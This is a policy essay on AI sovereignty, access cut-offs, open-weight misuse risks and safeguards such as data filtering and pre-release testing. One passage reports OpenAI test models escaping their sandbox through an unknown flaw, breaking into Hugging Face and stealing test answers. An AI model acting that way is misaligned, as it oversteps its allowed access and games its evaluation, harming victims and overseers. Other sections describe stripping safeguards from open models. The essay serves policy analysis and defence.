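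The institutes mostly ran each test once, with few reviewers per language, and both models were already old when the results came out in January 2026. A further joint exercise tested agents, which carry out tasks with software tools rather than only replying. The UK AI Security Institute reports that agents working in English passed about 40 per cent of the safety tests, only marginally more than in other languages overall. In the best combinations of model and type of risk, they passed about 60 to 70 per cent, compared with about 99 per cent in the earlier conversational tests. This comparison is rough because the exercises used different models and data. Still, safety seems to fall far more when moving from conversation to agents than when moving from English to another language, and this larger drop affects English speakers too.

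### Banks without Mythos

After Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, Michael Theurer, chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, said that German banks understood the threat from the model but could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying" in their software. He also feared that companies without the model might come to depend on help from the state, according to StratNews Global's *EU Should Seek Access To Anthropic’s Mythos*. The Bundesbank's president, Joachim Nagel, was worried about competition as well as security, and argued in Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) that all relevant institutions should have access.

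British banks were still waiting for access to Mythos in late May. iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model* reports that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, blamed "the process with the US administration" for the delay and said Anthropic was willing to let them try the model. He argued that no country could deal with the risk by protecting only its own banks, because banks are so interconnected. By that argument, excluding foreign banks is a risk for the United States too, since an American bank that had fixed all its own software could still lose money if an attack stopped a British bank from paying it.

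Some American defenders also had to wait for access. CISA, the US government's cyberdefence agency, got full access to Mythos Preview only around 10 June, two months after the first partners, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access after the export order of 12 June, while some early testers, such as Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the preview version. Within three days of the order, cybersecurity experts were urging Washington to lift it, according to *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026).

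Neither Theurer nor Bailey cited a break-in that access would have prevented. The harm is a reasonable inference, and its size depends on how much better Mythos was than the models that banks could already buy. Some experts told Reuters that fears of unfettered hacking with Mythos were overstated. Schneier (2026), a prominent security expert, goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, the excluded banks lost little. He also complains that Anthropic won't release the details that outsiders need to check its results.

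Any advantage the chosen organisations had didn't last long. By mid-August, a new Chinese model, GLM-5.3, was nearly as good at hacking as American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Its developer, Z.ai, offered to let open-source maintainers scan their code with a GLM model. Once Z.ai published the weights, any bank able to run the model could check its own code, but attackers could use the model too.

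### The break-in at Hugging Face

Defenders who pay for a leading model may still find that it won't help them in an emergency. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and moved between internal networks over a weekend. To work out what it had done, staff needed AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

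Hugging Face's staff first tried leading closed models through APIs. The log contained real attack commands, and the suppliers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, on the company's own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

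David Sacks, the former AI czar, argued that safeguards had harmed defence and that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, said such models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports both reactions. In its own account, Hugging Face is more cautious, calling the episode "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It recommends that defenders choose and test in advance a capable model they can run themselves.

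The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own models. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal model, both made less likely to refuse such tasks. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied programs to it. They used the flaw to get online and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. OpenAI's security team also noticed the activity.

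Hugging Face is an American company, so its nationality did not cause its difficulty. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding the company to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models. A small foreign bank might find it harder to join such a programme. It might also find it harder to run GLM-5.2, which requires machines and engineers that Hugging Face already had. For a bank that has these, an open-weight model is a useful backup if a supplier's model refuses its requests or the supplier cuts off its access.

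### Would fear of cut-off create new frontier developers?

The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 strengthened the case for AI sovereignty abroad, according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance. The memo draws on a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment five days after the order. Foreign reactions to the order focused more on Washington's "kill switch" than on the dangerous abilities that prompted it. The memo adds that cyberattacks, biosecurity and rogue agents have not been central to sovereignty debates. A government that builds a model because it fears dependence may therefore give safety a low priority.

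Many of these governments seem less likely to reach the frontier. Their projects tend to aim for cheaper models that suit neglected languages and markets, and many lack clear funding and expertise. A weak national model with poor safeguards mainly endangers its own users. The greater worry is a rich state or group of states that can build a very capable model and is rushing to catch up. Its safety team might well be small, though this is a guess based on the Apertus project, which had only about a hundred people in all roles.

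More suppliers could also make the world safer. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warns that reliance on a few software platforms, cloud providers or AI models makes a single failure more damaging, according to CoinGeek's *IMF warns of financial risks as AI boosts cyberattacks*. Suppose a country's 20 banks all use one AI supplier, which has a 5 per cent chance each year of a failure that stops their work. If five suppliers served four banks each, with the same chance of failure and no shared weaknesses, one supplier's failure would stop work at four banks instead of all 20.

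| | One supplier | Five independent suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks affected each year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that all 20 banks stop in the same year | 5% | 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 5% | 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23% |

For banking, five suppliers are clearly better, because a country can cope much more easily with losing four banks for a while than with losing all of them. But if a model helps someone release a pathogen, or an agent escapes its developer's control, a single failure can harm people everywhere. In those cases the last row of the table matters most, because each of the five suppliers would need to cut its chance of failure to about 1 per cent a year to keep the chance of at least one failure at 5 per cent.

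The benefit for banking also depends on how independent the suppliers are. Five national models built on Llama might share a flaw, and a fault at one cloud company could stop them all.

Concentrated power is a separate concern. The Stanford memo says that if the leading models pull far ahead of the rest, the United States could gain "unprecedented insight and international leverage". Even people who trust the current American government may not trust every future one with that much power. New developers could limit that power, but only if their models were good enough to replace American ones, and models that good could also do serious damage.

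### When limited access protects people

The main argument for limiting access is that it gives defenders time. The UK AI Security Institute describes the lag between closed and open models' hacking abilities as a period in which defenders can prepare. During that time the developer can also watch for misuse, which it can't do once people run their own copies.

Delay helps only if people repair software in the meantime. The industry usually discloses a flaw publicly 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch (a repair to the software) if that comes sooner. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* explains that this gives users time to install the patch before attackers can exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports flaws in open-source software to the maintainers and keeps a public count. Openwall (2026), a security site, quoted the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November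 figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, clearing the existing backlog would take almost four years. Actual progress may be faster than this count, because Anthropic doesn't necessarily hear about every patch and maintainers had had little time to deal with the newest reports. Even so, finding flaws was evidently no longer the main obstacle. Giving Mythos to more banks would have produced more reports without adding people to repair the open-source software that those banks share.

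Two days after the November count, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks. Restricting access to Mythos Preview had therefore given defenders about seven months, and maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. The IMF warned that such protection would erode quickly and was unlikely to replace lasting defences, according to Security World Market's *IMF warns AI fuels security risks in financial sector*.

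Delaying wider release works best when competitors are far behind, maintainers have enough staff to make repairs, and the organisations with early access maintain software that many others use. It does much less to protect a bank's own software, because no outside partner is likely to examine it.

A small number of developers should also be easier to oversee. One letter from the US government could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5, but no government could have recalled every copy of GLM-5.2. Yet limiting public access doesn't control what a developer does internally. The stronger of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, and OpenAI had deliberately left its usual safeguards off for the test. Afterwards, OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. This kind of scrutiny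 has to cover models that the public never sees.

Financial regulators want both caution and cooperation. In a letter published by the Financial Stability Board (2026), an international body he chairs, Bailey called cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI and asked governments to support "safe and responsible model release". In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, he writes that no country can isolate itself from these risks and asks for international coordination on testing models before wider deployment. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF paper by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), also calls for stronger coordination and notes that companies have limited incentives of their own to manage cyber risk properly.

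Delay benefits anyone who uses the repaired software. The disadvantages fall mainly on organisations that have their own software to protect and no early access. Bailey considers Britain well placed partly because of its AI Security Institute, but most countries have no equivalent. Kenya helped test safeguards in Swahili, but the reported list of countries that got Mythos access in June included no African country. Kenyan banks had to wait for others to repair the software they shared, and had to check their own software with whatever models they could get.

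## What safety risks come with open-weight access?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, whether they are an education ministry adapting it for local pupils or a criminal who wants it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The best-measured risk is hacking, where open models have improved quickly and their safeguards do little to prevent misuse. Evidence on biological weapons is thinner and older. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, a promising protection that survives release, although a country could still change such a model's values.

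### Why the developer loses control

A model's refusals of dangerous requests depend on the same weights as its tone and political leanings, so training that changes one can change the others. Nothing in the model's files distinguishes a government ministry adapting it for local use from a criminal removing its refusals.

Developers of closed models also have defences outside the weights. They filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, ban accounts and fix weaknesses as they find them. Someone who runs a downloaded copy of an open model can leave out the filters, and the developer never sees the requests. Hosts that sell access to open models could monitor their own customers, but a determined criminal would avoid hosts that do.

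The developer of an open-weight model can't recall a bad version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It couldn't have done the same with its larger open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, which people download more than three million times a month. It could publish a corrected model, but users could keep running the old one.

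Altered copies of open-weight models appear quickly. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that hundreds of versions of GPT-OSS without its safeguards followed its release. Many people presumably want such copies for harmless reasons, such as writing crime fiction. But altered models are already causing harm, even when they aren't frontier models. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

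### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the UK's AISI have both tested leading Chinese open-weight models. In May 2026, CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months across hacking, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

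V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but this hardly slowed the testers. One long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. V4 Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, after Moonshot had launched it as a service but before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, the model had to build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In the other, it had to break into a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

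K3 was clearly behind the leading American models. It reached step 17 of the network attack on average, while they reached step 28.5. K3 did not turn any of the 41 browser flaws into the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the target. The American models did this with an average of 20 flaws.

However, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a bank with a competent security team should be much safer than this result suggests, though a rural clinic might not be.

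CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the safeguards of the model that Hugging Face used after its break-in. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build attacks on software without stating one. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not modify the weights, so it regards these results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model.

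CAISI and AISI separately tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills, and both found them comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI's result helps corroborate CAISI's, since CAISI is part of the US government and isn't neutral about Chinese models.

These results were soon out of date because Moonshot published the much stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. This was an experiment, but criminals can read the same fixes, which should worry anyone who installs updates late.

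### OpenAI's test of GPT-OSS

Testing a model only as released reveals little about what an attacker could turn it into. Before publishing GPT-OSS in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained one version to comply with nearly every unsafe request, and others to be as capable as possible at biology or hacking.

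On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered GPT-OSS beat the company's closed model o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1 with web access. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company's safety advisory group concluded that even the altered GPT-OSS did not reach the "High" threshold in biology or hacking, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

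In this comparison, OpenAI didn't try to make the other open models dangerous too. With the same treatment they might have matched GPT-OSS, which would make its release matter even less. The weak point is that OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the final decision itself. Still, it did more than its competitors. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without presenting comparable tests, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

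### Marginal risk

OpenAI based its decision partly on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what would have happened anyway:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals using existing tools would carry out 20 serious attacks next year, and the release of a new open model would raise that to 23. The marginal risk is three attacks, even if the criminals use the new model for all 23.

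How much risk an open-weight release adds depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI found that on most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of GPT-OSS. But suppose there are 20 attacks to begin with, and five developers then release models one after another, each adding two attacks. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, yet the total has risen to 30. A single developer can reasonably take its competitors' releases as given, but a government writing rules for all of them should compare the total with a world in which none of them had released a model.

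Comparisons with closed models also need care, because AISI and CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, while the public gets those models with the safeguards on. A criminal may therefore get more help from a weaker open model that never refuses than from a stronger closed one. But closed models' safeguards sometimes fail, as Amazon's researchers showed with Claude Fable 5, and each failure reduces the extra help a criminal gets from the open model.

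A shorter capability lag raises the risk from open models as a group, because it leaves defenders less time. Suppose they start repairing software when the first closed model gains a new hacking ability, and fix half of the remaining flaws every six months. If an open model gains the same ability L months later, the share of flaws still open to attack is:

share = 2^(−L/6)

| Lag | Flaws still open |
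|---|---|
| 10 months | 31% |
| 7 months | 45% |
| 4 months | 63% |

AISI estimated the lag in hacking at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. In this example, cutting the lag from ten months to four doubles the number of flaws that attackers can still use. But the example assumes a repair rate that is probably optimistic for open-source software. By November, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the open-source flaws reported through Project Glasswing. If 88 per cent of flaws are still open after seven months, about 93 per cent would be open after four, and the shorter lag would make little difference.

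When several open models have similar abilities, withholding one of them does very little to reduce risk.

The lag also varies by subject. In results published by Amazon (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro beat the closed models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on a software engineering test, but scored 35.7 per cent on a test of scientific computing, where GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9 per cent. If open models are also this far behind in biology, defenders against biological attacks have more time to prepare than defenders against hacking, but vaccines and disease surveillance also take much longer to improve than software.

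### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Leaving dangerous information out of a model's training data makes it harder to get that information from the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on text filtered to remove documents relevant to biological weapons. A program first searched every document for worrying terms. Any document with at least two of them went to a small language model trained to tell risky documents from ordinary biology. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this second check and removed every document with at least two of the terms, which was 8 to 9 per cent of the total. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

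The filtered models kept their general knowledge but did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of risky biology. The researchers then trained them on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The models were still substantially resistant to learning it after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as the best earlier protections had withstood.

That attempt used two chips for about 17 hours, so the computing required would not stop a serious attacker, though the difficulty of finding the right text might. The public dataset the researchers used was a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons information, and it was part of a collection that had cost over $200,000 to produce. Nobody knows how much harder it would be to assemble a dataset of real weapons information.

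Filtering could offer less protection when a model has a search tool, because the filtered models used the answer well when the researchers gave them a passage containing it. An attacker who can find such a passage can also read it, which reduces the concern, but a good model might explain it to someone who couldn't otherwise understand it.

The models were also small and weak by current standards, and the tests were multiple-choice questions. Results from a larger model, GPT-OSS, are less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training it, but Wallace and colleagues found that it still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. Halving the text is a much weaker measure than removing it, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But they suggest that others shouldn't assume filtering worked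 just because a developer says it filtered its data.

A list of English keywords won't catch a dangerous document in Russian. Casper and colleagues name the many languages of internet text as one reason filtering is hard to scale up.

### Training a model to resist changes

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to alter. Some train the model against simulated attacks. Others use circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal signals when a dangerous subject comes up. Papers introducing such defences often report that the defences withstand thousands of hostile training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, independent testers have usually defeated them within several hundred training steps. The tougher defences also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

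For the ministry, accidental damage matters more than attacks. O'Brien and colleagues trained their protected models further on harmless encyclopedia text, much as the ministry might train its tutor on textbooks. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but filtering remained effective. The text was in English, so it is unknown whether filtering would hold up as well after training in Thai or Swahili.

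Filtering and circuit breaking work better together. Circuit breaking stopped filtered models from using dangerous passages given to them, which filtering alone could not do. No combination stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. Teaching a model false information about dangerous biology gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the model's scores on the tests it was meant to fail.

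### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release means giving people limited access first and publishing the weights last. During the early stages, the developer can still watch how people use the model, fix problems or decide not to publish. Kimi K3 had a short staged release. Moonshot launched the service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, four days before that date. This left far too little time to prepare any defences, but a government warning could have arrived before the release became irreversible.

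Some proposals would keep a model partly closed for longer. The developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own server, tie the model to particular chips, or encrypt it so that it works only with the developer's help. Casper and colleagues treat these as possible steps towards full release. This kind of encryption currently works only for models with tens of millions of weights, while K3 has 2.8 trillion. All three methods would also mean that the developer or its government could again cut off access by withdrawing cooperation, which is the risk that leads many countries to want open weights.

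### The argument over openness

Supporters of open weights say outsiders can inspect these models in ways that no API allows. Even AISI, which warns of a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse, needs open weights for some of its safety research. Supporters also point to Hugging Face, whose staff could investigate a break-in at the company only with a model that didn't refuse to help. Open weights also offer some freedom from censorship, as the retrained versions of DeepSeek's R1 show.

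Critics reply that most of these benefits don't require publishing the most dangerous models. Developers can give researchers and trusted defenders special access, and a model that tutors students in algebra doesn't need the ability to break into company networks. Critics also stress that publishing too soon is the worse mistake, because a developer can still release a model it has held back but can't recall one it has published. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues acknowledged that there had not yet been widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but argued that the world might discover a dangerous threshold only after a model had crossed it. They added that a single disaster could turn the public against openness altogether.

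Supporters of open weights can reasonably reply that special access depends on someone granting it, as the banks left without Mythos discovered. Caution also harms people, though the victims are harder to identify. For example, a hospital may never find a flaw in its network because it has no model good enough to look for it.

Keeping weights private didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face either, though OpenAI could stop its models once it knew what they were doing.

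The companies that signed July's open letter have commercial interests in this debate, but so do people on the other side. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, described AISI's findings as a shrinking gap between a "controllable frontier" and a "lawless" one. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism". His warning sounds more like a worry about who profits from AI than about misuse.

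In *開放權重之爭* ("The dispute over open weights"), the Taiwanese blogger knightmare (2026) usefully describes the choice between open and closed models as one about who bears the risk, who can see it and who can stop it. The supplier of a closed model can see and stop misuse, but can also misjudge customers or abuse its power over them. With an open model, these responsibilities pass to whoever runs it, which could be a careful ministry or a criminal.

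### Can safeguards leave values open to change?

The critics are most afraid of what a model can do, while the ministry mainly wants to change how it uses language and the values it expresses. The two sides would have less to argue about if developers could stop others from altering a model's capabilities but still let them adjust its language and values.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a reason to think this is partly possible. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. Knowledge of how to alter a virus is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. Rudeness, willingness to help with harmful requests and loyalty to a set of principles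 don't depend on precise knowledge, so later training can easily bring them out. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the experiments so far. It also suits the ministry, which could still train a model on how Jordanian families talk about religion after information about weaponising viruses had been filtered out.

| Protection | Would it hinder adaptation to local values? |
|---|---|
| Filtering out dangerous biology | Hardly, though a crude filter might weaken biology lessons |
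| Filtering out "toxic" text | Possibly, because cultures disagree about what is offensive |
| Training to resist changes | Yes, if it blocks harmless training too or makes the model less fluent |
| Staged release | Only until the weights come out |
| Keeping part of the model with the developer | Yes, because the developer could restrict changes or withdraw the model |

Hacking skills are much harder to separate from legitimate ones, because the knowledge needed to attack a program overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write or repair one. Casper and colleagues list filtering such mixed abilities as an unsolved problem. A model that knew nothing about software flaws would be little use to a bank trying to find flaws in its own systems. The same difficulty affects refusals. GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests but built attacks when nobody mentioned a bad purpose.

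Filtering also can't guarantee other safe behaviour, such as being honest with users and accepting human control, because that depends on a model's tendencies rather than its knowledge. Anyone who can retrain a model's values can probably change these tendencies too, perhaps by accident. The ministry would have to test its tutor for deception and resistance to human control after every round of training, whatever the original developer had done.

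Finally, someone has to decide what counts as dangerous. Almost every government would agree to leave out instructions for making a nerve agent, but they would disagree about advice on organising a protest, which some consider a threat to national security. A developer that filtered out protest advice would be building one government's politics into the model, and later users would find it very hard to remove. The case for permanent safeguards is therefore strongest for a short list of mass-casualty weapons, where the knowledge is specialised and few people have a legitimate need for it.

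## Which policies could widen access and keep models safe?

No single available policy makes models fit local values better, reduces the risk of losing access and preserves safe behaviour, so governments have to combine several. Shared safety testing in more languages is probably the best value for money, because it costs little and makes the other policies safer, but governments have promised very little of it.

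### Promises of assured access

An assured-access agreement is a contract or treaty that limits a supplier's right to withdraw a model. It directly addresses the risk of being cut off and leaves the safeguards in place, because people keep using the model through the developer's own service. It doesn't change the model's values unless it also covers adaptation.

A contract with the developer is the easiest version to get, but it offers little protection against the developer's government, because contracts normally excuse a company from doing what the law forbids. The compensation would also be small. If the education ministry pays $7.5 million a year for its tutor and loses the service for 18 days, a refund for those days would be about $370,000. That might cover some of the disruption, but it wouldn't affect a US government decision about national security.

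A stronger promise has to come from the supplier's government, and it is credible only if breaking it would cost that government more than it gained. A treaty is harder to abandon than an executive order, which the next president can revoke alone. But trade treaties usually have exceptions for national security, which was the US government's reason for the June order. Some terms would help even with such an exception:

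- **Advance licences.** The government authorises named customers, such as schools and hospitals, for a fixed period. Cutting them off then requires a separate decision about each group.
- **Notice.** Customers get several weeks to switch, except in a narrowly defined emergency.
- **Partial withdrawal.** The supplier blocks the dangerous ability and keeps the rest of the model running. Fable 5 came back with a filter against one technique, so this is sometimes possible.
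- **A deposit.** Before any dispute, the supplier puts the weights of an older model on machines in the customer's country. The customer then has to trust nobody's future conduct, but the supplier loses some control over the model and thieves gain another target.

The memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance discusses a bargain in which the United States offers assured access to frontier models in exchange for safety and security commitments. Participants in the workshop that led to the memo doubted that other countries would trust American assurances. Without that trust, a country needs leverage, such as critical minerals, cheap energy, valuable local data or a market too large for suppliers to lose. The memo gives India's data and Brazil's energy as examples. A country may be able to use its leverage only once, because suppliers will then look for alternatives.

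Malawi has much less to bargain with than India, so assured access would probably go first to the countries that need it least. Philanthropic organisations have begun to broker agreements between American developers and poorer countries for specific uses. An AI tutor would suit such an agreement. Nobody knows whether the approach can grow beyond individual projects.

The US government's main offer to foreign customers is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department chooses among them, and federal agencies help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The order requires every package to comply with American export controls, so a customer could buy one and still lose access to its best model under another order like June's.

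Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS criticised the programme two months before that happened. According to the summary in Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026), they argue that many countries want to define AI sovereignty for themselves and have little interest in Washington's definition. Scanlon and Chilukuri want the programme to offer ways to process sensitive data without exposing it to the supplier, infrastructure that can withstand failures, credible local partners, and carefully evaluated open-weight models. Only the open-weight models would give customers something that Washington can't take back. Including them would mean accepting the safety risks of open weights, which is why the two call for careful evaluation.

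The programme may also struggle to deliver what it does offer. The Stanford memo describes the US government's financing tools, including the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, as hard to use effectively. It suggests they could do the most good by reducing investors' risk in places where American companies wouldn't otherwise go.

### Local values within fixed safety rules

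A developer can let governments or users choose a model's values while keeping a minimum set of safety rules for everyone. OpenAI's localised versions of ChatGPT already work roughly this way. Of all the policies, this one does the most to match models to their users' values at low cost, and it keeps the developer's filters and monitoring in place. It doesn't reduce the risk that a supplier cuts off a country's access, and a country that adapts its schools to one supplier's product may find it harder to stop using it.

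Developers usually set the minimum restrictions on their models now, and can change them without consulting other countries. A developer's home government also has some influence, as Anthropic's negotiations over Fable 5 showed. An international body would give other countries a say, but its members would disagree about which restrictions to include. They would easily agree to ban help with making nerve agents, but many might also vote to ban "subversive" advice, which is a reason to keep the common minimum short and exclude political speech.

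Requests for censorship are the hardest cases. Suppose the ministry asks for three changes to its tutor:

1. It should spend more time on the country's independence movement. This is ordinary curriculum design, and the supplier can agree.
2. It should avoid discussing sex with pupils under twelve. Many parents would want this, and the tutor can tell a child to ask a teacher.
3. It should deny that the army massacred civilians in 1985. The supplier should refuse, because the change would make the tutor deceive its users about a fact.

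Many real requests fall between the second and the third. For example, the ministry might want the tutor to leave out the massacre without denying it. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will tell users when a law has forced it to omit something. A similar rule would help here, because pupils would at least learn that information was missing. The supplier could also limit the change to the school tutor and keep its general product available to adults, who could then adjust it to their own values.

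Refusal has limited effect, though, because a government can block the general product, or download an open-weight model and train it to censor. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* points out that China applies its content controls to foreign developers too. A developer that won't deceive its users about Chinese politics therefore has to stay out of that market, and people there lose access. Tanner and colleagues warn that sovereign systems can become tools of "digital authoritarianism", and localised foreign systems carry the same danger if suppliers agree to everything a government asks.

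### Tests before release

The policies above mostly concern closed models. For open weights, Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach in which how openly a developer may release a model depends on the evidence that it is safe. Developers would publish weights only if they had credible evidence that they could mitigate the risks, and would otherwise restrict access. Safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would set the thresholds, governments would enforce them, and funders would support safeguards and public preparation.

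The proposal responds to a real gap, because one company can decide a model is too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with hardly any testing. Treating all open models alike would also be a mistake, since some of the ten most downloaded text models in 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. A school tutor built on a small one needs much less scrutiny than a model that can break into a company's network.

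Much depends on what counts as credible evidence. Because anyone can retrain an open model, the developer would have to test a version deliberately made dangerous, as OpenAI did with GPT-OSS. A strict standard would probably have stopped the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Mythos 5 in simulated attacks. But withholding one of several similar models does little good, so the leading American and Chinese developers would both have to take part. If they did, the most capable open models would arrive later and the ministry's reserve model would be somewhat weaker.

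Just Security recommends that the US government control which models enter the American market rather than who may publish weights. A capable model could enter only after passing tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. The rule would apply equally to American and Chinese models, open and closed. Testing would continue after launch, and the government could remove a model that later failed. Anthropic also supports mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, though it wants separate measures against Chinese companies that distil American models.

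Several bodies could do the testing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body under government supervision, similar to the one that regulates American stockbrokers. A bill called the Great American AI Act would have CAISI run a network of approved auditors. Just Security would ultimately prefer a neutral international agency whose results all governments accept. Such an agency would suit the ministry best, because the ministry could rely on the results without trusting Washington or Beijing.

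Market access is easier to control for some uses than others. Ferrari (2026) observes in *The best AI you can own is Chinese* that Western restrictions on DeepSeek have mostly targeted its app. Germany asked Apple and Google to remove it, Italy stopped the company from processing Italians' data, and Australia barred it from official devices. None of this affects a downloaded model running on the user's own machine. A failed test could still keep a model out of government offices, banks and the catalogues of large cloud companies, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who already had the weights.

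Ferrari therefore wants catalogues to list each model's lineage, including which models were used in its training, who has altered it since and which tests it has passed. Lineage is often hard to guess. For example, the American company Thinking Machines has said it used a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, in training its own open model, Inkling. The ministry could use this information to check whether anyone had tested the exact version it planned to download.

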